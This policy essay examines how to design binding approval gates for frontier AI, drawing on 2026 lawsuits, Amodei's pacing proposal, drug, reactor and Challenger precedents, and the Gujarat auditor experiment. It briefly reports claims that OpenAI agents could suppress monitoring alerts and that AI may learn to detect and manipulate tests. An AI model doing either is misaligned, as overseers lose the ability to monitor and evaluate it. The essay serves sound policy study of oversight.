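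OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and pointed to the technical reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). But Boone reports that the complaint cites OpenAI's own statements that its agents could suppress monitoring alerts and that more capable models are harder to supervise. Companies may conclude that candid reports help prosecutors, but the complaint also gives them a reason to be open, because much of it concerns what OpenAI allegedly failed to disclose.

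### Is compliance a defence in court?

Under the AI laws, no official judges whether a model is safe enough to release, so companies get nothing like the protection from lawsuits that premarket approval gives medical device makers. SB 53 contains no safe harbour for companies that obey it. American courts usually treat compliance with a safety law as evidence that a company took reasonable care, but they can still find that the company should have done more.

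The protection may be greater in practice, because a jury deciding what reasonable care means for an AI model will look for a benchmark, and the companies' own frameworks are the most obvious one. Lauren Edelman identified the same problem in employment law, where employers' own procedures came to define compliance.

The 2026 suits have not tested whether obeying a safety law protects a company. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, sued OpenAI on October 14 under their consumer protection laws. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions and self-harm and that OpenAI misled the public about its safety. In its published replies, OpenAI describes its safeguards for children and says it is willing to work with the states, but it doesn't claim this defence. The defence would not help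 much against a charge of deception, because a company can follow its framework and still mislead its customers.

Some of the eight states' demands would go further than any of the three laws. The states ask courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values. That would put the burden of proof on the developer, as drug law does. But "aligned with human values" is a very vague standard, and a judge would have to decide what evidence meets it.

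Europe's new product liability rules will make failure to comply more costly. From December 9, 2026, they will hold makers of defective software liable without proof of fault. A court may presume that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety requirements, but meeting those requirements does not prove that the product is safe.

### Dario Amodei's proposal

Anthropic's chief executive now wants an outsider to be able to say no. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, rejects a general pause in AI development but outlines five elements of a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes most of them in detail:

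- Companies would assess the risks of every frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as examiners work inside large banks.
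- A company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one.
- An agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching safeguards.

The proposed wait is 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (2026). This shorter wait is consistent with Anthropic's argument that a company cannot slow down very far alone. It also means that Anthropic has not yet tried the restriction it recommends for everyone.

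Parekh calls the power to block training "something close to a license to train". The comparison holds only if a developer must wait for permission. If training may start unless the agency objects, a small or overworked agency would stop very little, and missing evidence would favour the developer. Amodei wants a defined administrative process so that officials cannot block models arbitrarily or in secret. That would protect developers from political pressure, but a slow process could let a dangerous training run finish before the agency decided.

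David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for example by making them too expensive for smaller rivals. Evaluators and audits cost a large company a much smaller share of its revenue than they would a new competitor. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had made a related objection to Amodei's first essay on the subject in September. He doubted that the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow.

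Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that people had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture before, and said it had continued to argue for regulation. The terms of the November proposal are a better reply. A company trying to capture its regulator would probably want federal law to override stricter state laws and protect it from lawsuits. Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas, and writes that "simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026). Under the proposal, the government could also block Anthropic's own models. None of this fully answers Karpf, because companies could still gain a great deal from helping to write the capability thresholds, and Anthropic rewrote two of its own thresholds when its models were near them.

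Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks prefers to rely on product liability. Amodei and Mowshowitz want to keep liability but think it is not enough on its own. A lawsuit can compensate people after an ordinary accident, but a catastrophe could cause more damage than any company could pay for, so the threat of being sued would not make a developer careful enough.

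OpenAI's leaders published their own essay on the same day, calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes, which developers would raise only as safeguards were shown to work. Parekh notes that they proposed no role for government and no means of enforcement. In September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner had introduced a bill to create an AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but President Trump would still have to sign any federal law, and his administration has tried to curtail the existing state laws.

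## Which design features made gates refuse

Drafters of the next AI law can borrow from existing gates, which differ in the nine features below. The gates for drugs and reactors have the clearest records of refusal.

| | Autonomous weapons | New drugs | Reactors | Company accounts | Challenger launch | Federal agencies' AI | AI companies' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody signs | Weapon waits | Drug stays off the market | New plant waits, running plant keeps running | Company breaks SEC rules | Launch waits | Agency must stop using the system | Release waits, under rules the company can change |
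| Burden of proof | Military sponsor | Company | Applicant, but often the NRC once a plant is running | Executives | Contractor, until the night before | Agency, on paper | Company's own staff |
| Can evidence fail the criterion? | Seldom | Yes, in controlled trials | Yes, against numerical limits | Mostly, under accounting rules | Seldom | Tests have no pass mark | Seldom |
| Certifier | Officials of the same department | Outside agency | Outside agency | Company's top executives | Contractor and NASA managers | Official in the same agency | Chief executive or other insiders |
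| Cost of a waiver | One official finds "urgent military need" | Looser route, with a further trial to follow | Case-by-case exemption | No routine waiver | One manager's decision | Yearly renewal, but reclassifying is easier | None needed |
| Publication | None | Approvals and some refusals | Most decisions | All certificates | None before the accident | Inventories with many blanks | Redacted reports, sometimes late |
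| Penalty for a false certificate | None known | Prosecution | Prosecution and fines | Up to 20 years in prison | None known | None known | Up to $1 million in California |
| Review after changes | If the weapon or its use changes greatly | For major changes | For changes to licence limits | Every quarter | Before every flight | Monitoring | For much more capable models |
| Known refusals | None | Half of first applications, 2000–2012 | A few, such as Oklo | One finance chief tried to resign | One, withdrawn that evening | None | Delays and limited releases |

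Comparing the seven gates cannot show which of the nine features matter, because the features occur together. The FDA and the NRC have most of them, while the Pentagon and the AI companies have few. Cases where one feature changed and the others stayed much the same are more informative.

### Defaults and the burden of proof

In 1962, Congress made drugs wait for approval and, in the same law, required companies to prove their drugs work, so either change could explain later refusals. Frances Kelsey had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the old default, which allowed a drug to be sold unless the FDA objected, but that took an unusually stubborn reviewer. Someone also has to enforce a strict default, and federal agencies missed their AI deadline without visible consequences.

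The evening before the Challenger launch was close to a controlled test of how the burden of proof affects a decision. The rocket, the data and the people stayed the same, but Thiokol changed its recommendation once its engineers had to prove that the launch was unsafe. NASA was also an important customer and had made its displeasure clear, which may explain part of the change. But requiring developers to prove safety gives them a motive to make the evidence look better than it is. FirstEnergy had to justify delaying its inspection at Davis-Besse, and did so with false letters.

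### Criteria that evidence can fail

The FDA's approvals of eteplirsen and aducanumab help isolate the effect of the standard of proof, which was looser than for other drugs while the agency, the default and the burden of proof were the same. But both drugs were for grave diseases with few treatments, so officials might have found another way to approve them.

But a numerical limit does not bind officials who are free to set it aside, as the NRC did with its own risk limit at Davis-Besse.

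"Adequate protection" restrained reactors because the AEC and the NRC turned the phrase into limits that an engineer can check. The Pentagon's directive sets no minimum for a weapon's reliability, so its phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment," apparently did not restrain weapons.

A reactor developer also has less room to argue that the gate does not apply. People agree on what a nuclear reactor is, but *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon. Neighbours can demand a hearing about a reactor and challenge the result in court, while disputes about a weapon stay inside the department that wants it.

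The AEC approved Fermi 1 under similarly loose wording, despite its own experts' doubts, so the wording alone did not cause the restraint. The contrast with weapons may also be smaller than it looks, because the NRC has judged dozens of applications, while the Pentagon may have received hardly any that it could refuse.

### Waivers, publicity, penalties and later changes

NASA's launch constraint shows that a rule can become almost meaningless when waivers are easy to issue. But making waivers hard to issue achieves little if agencies can avoid the rule more easily another way, such as by reclassifying a federal AI system. The 2025 rules made reclassifying easier and left the waiver almost unchanged, which allows a rough before-and-after comparison. The share of uses that agencies treated as high-impact fell only modestly, and other changes to the inventories may explain some of the drop.

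Publication restrains a project only if some reader can act on what is published. The FDA's published doubts about aducanumab did not stop the approval, but Medicare could act on them by limiting payment. Outsiders cannot judge a gate whose decisions are secret. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called the Pentagon's earlier review "incredibly rigorous", while Horowitz calls the current one a "simple checklist". Outsiders have no published decisions they could use to check either description.

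Other people signed in place of the two FDA officials and Thiokol's Allan McDonald, so a penalty works better if the rule names the signer and lets nobody else sign instead. Sarbanes-Oxley has such a rule, though the signature's effect is hard to separate from that of stricter auditing.

The evidence on repeated reviews is thin. The armed drone case suggests that a new use should trigger a new decision. NASA, however, reviewed its boosters before every flight and still came to accept growing damage. Another review is more useful if the reviewers compare the product with the original standard instead of whatever they last accepted.

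The effect of independence is especially hard to isolate, because the outside agencies also have strict defaults and testable criteria. Independence also doesn't guarantee strictness, since the NRC was independent when it let Davis-Besse keep running. A randomised experiment on pollution auditors in India comes much closer to measuring what changes when a company no longer chooses and pays the people who check it.

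### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollution and reports to the state regulator. The regulator could disqualify auditors who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit that could cost 40,000 to do properly, so auditors were probably skipping many of the measurements.

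Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They studied 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory could not choose another.
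- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At factories under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of readings for airborne particles exceeded the legal limit. In unannounced re-checks, 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the re-checks. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal.

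The new rules reduced false reports by about 80%:

28.8% − 23.4% = 5.4%.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they too reported more violations under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding firms that were more honest.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The reduction was mostly in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. A few extremely high readings under the old rules contributed to the result. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

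They attribute the pattern to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was below 1.5 times the limit, so factories slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report.

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checking together, so they could not measure how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but it began at the same time for every factory under the new rules. The researchers also argue that the parts support one another. With re-checks alone, for instance, factories could still look for a lenient auditor. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits worth $7,300. The experiment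 lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have started colluding with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI evaluators

AI evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers take part voluntarily and control access to their next models, so evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings. Evaluators also get some of their money from developers. A regulator could adopt the Gujarat arrangement by charging all developers a levy, choosing the evaluator and having another team repeat some of the tests. A leading AI company could afford such an audit. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a basic one would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a more thorough one $1 million or more.

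Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives reviewers partial independence from the company. It rules out people whose income and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies, but Anthropic still selects the reviewers.

Randomly assigning AI evaluators would be harder than randomly assigning auditors in Gujarat, where 42 firms held the same kind of certificate. METR has perhaps 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, 15 to 20. If only one organisation can test for a particular danger, a regulator has nobody else to assign. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a client's business, as AI evaluators probably would.

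Re-checking may be the hardest part to copy for AI. Two laboratories can measure the same chimney in the same way and compare the result with a legal limit, but two honest AI evaluators can disagree because one is better at drawing out a model's abilities, and there is often no agreed limit to compare their results with. Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks because the developer may have changed the product. Anthropic also acknowledges that AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, a problem that does not arise with chimneys.

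A re-check adds little if both evaluators miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, examine this problem for AI systems that audit other AI systems. If two systems each miss a fault with probability p, and their misses have correlation ρ, the chance that both miss it is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p).

Suppose p, the chance that each system misses a fault, is 20%. If the misses are unrelated, both systems miss the fault only 4% of the time. If the correlation is 0.8, perhaps because the auditor is built on the same model as the system it checks, both miss it 16.8% of the time, so the auditor adds very little. Ghanem and Al-Bander also warn that auditors often rely on records that the audited company could have altered, whereas the colleges in Gujarat took their own samples.

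Someone must also have the power to act on truthful reports. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but Anthropic does not have to hold back a model after an unfavourable review from METR.

### What a binding gate costs

A gate that can stop dangerous projects will also delay good ones. Like a slow drug review, a slow AI gate could lead to deaths, for example by delaying a model that helps doctors or finds security flaws before attackers do.

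Developers will also look for ways around a strict gate, such as describing a product so that it falls under an exemption. If the gate covers only public release, internal use becomes more attractive, even though it has risks of its own.

The more an approval is worth, the more companies will spend to influence the certifier and the standard. Brundage and colleagues also warn that startups might abandon products rather than undergo even a basic audit, and that a surge in demand for audits could encourage auditors to be less thorough.

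Strict requirements can also divert effort from more serious dangers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led work on Anthropic's new policy says that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". The writer is an insider defending looser rules, but staff who must pass a particular test have less time to look for other dangers.

### Rewriting a weak rule

Suppose a law says, "The chief executive shall certify that risks are acceptable." No test result could force a refusal, because the chief executive decides what "acceptable" means. The replacements below, read in order, form a rule under which a test result could force a refusal. The numbers are illustrative.

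| Original words | Replacement | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| "The chief executive" | A panel that the regulator appoints, and pays from a levy on all developers, | The panel knows the model less well than its makers do, and qualified people are scarce |
| "shall certify" | must approve each model before its developer releases it or gives it to more than 50 employees, | Useful models wait, including those that would help safety research |
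| "that" | on evidence, a random fifth of which a second team has repeated, that | Testing takes longer, and more people see confidential details |
| "risks" | expert testers seeking help with the listed biological and cyber attacks | Dangers that are not on the list escape |
| "are acceptable" | succeed in fewer than 1% of attempts, with 95% confidence. | Stronger filters block more legitimate users, and 1% may be the wrong limit |
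| Nothing on waivers | Only a minister may waive this rule, for 30 days at a time and with published reasons. | The government responds more slowly in a real emergency |
| Nothing on publication | The panel publishes every decision, including refusals. | Attackers and rivals may learn about weaknesses |
| Nothing on penalties | The chief executive signs that the evidence is complete and loses a year's bonus if it is not, even if a subordinate was to blame. | Some honest executives lose money, and lawyers slow down submissions |
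| Nothing on changes | Approval lapses if the developer retrains the model or weakens a safeguard. | Frequent updates could overwhelm the panel |

The 1% limit lets the panel refuse a model because the evidence is too thin. Suppose the testers' true success rate is exactly 1%. The chance that they fail in every one of n independent attempts is 0.99ⁿ. After 100 attempts it is still about 37%, so 100 failures in a row would not satisfy the rule. The chance first falls below 5% at 299 attempts:

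0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

If each attempt takes a day, ten expert testers need about six weeks, even if none of them succeeds. The developer pays for that time whether or not the model is dangerous.

The 50-employee limit has a loophole, because 50 people can run thousands of AI agents. A drafter worried about automated research might instead cap the computing power available to an unapproved model, but outsiders would find that cap harder to check.

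The rule also doesn't let the panel consider what competitors have released. If a foreign model without safeguards already offers attackers the same help, a refusal gives up the new model's benefits and prevents little harm. But letting the panel consider those releases would bring back the problem with marginal risk.
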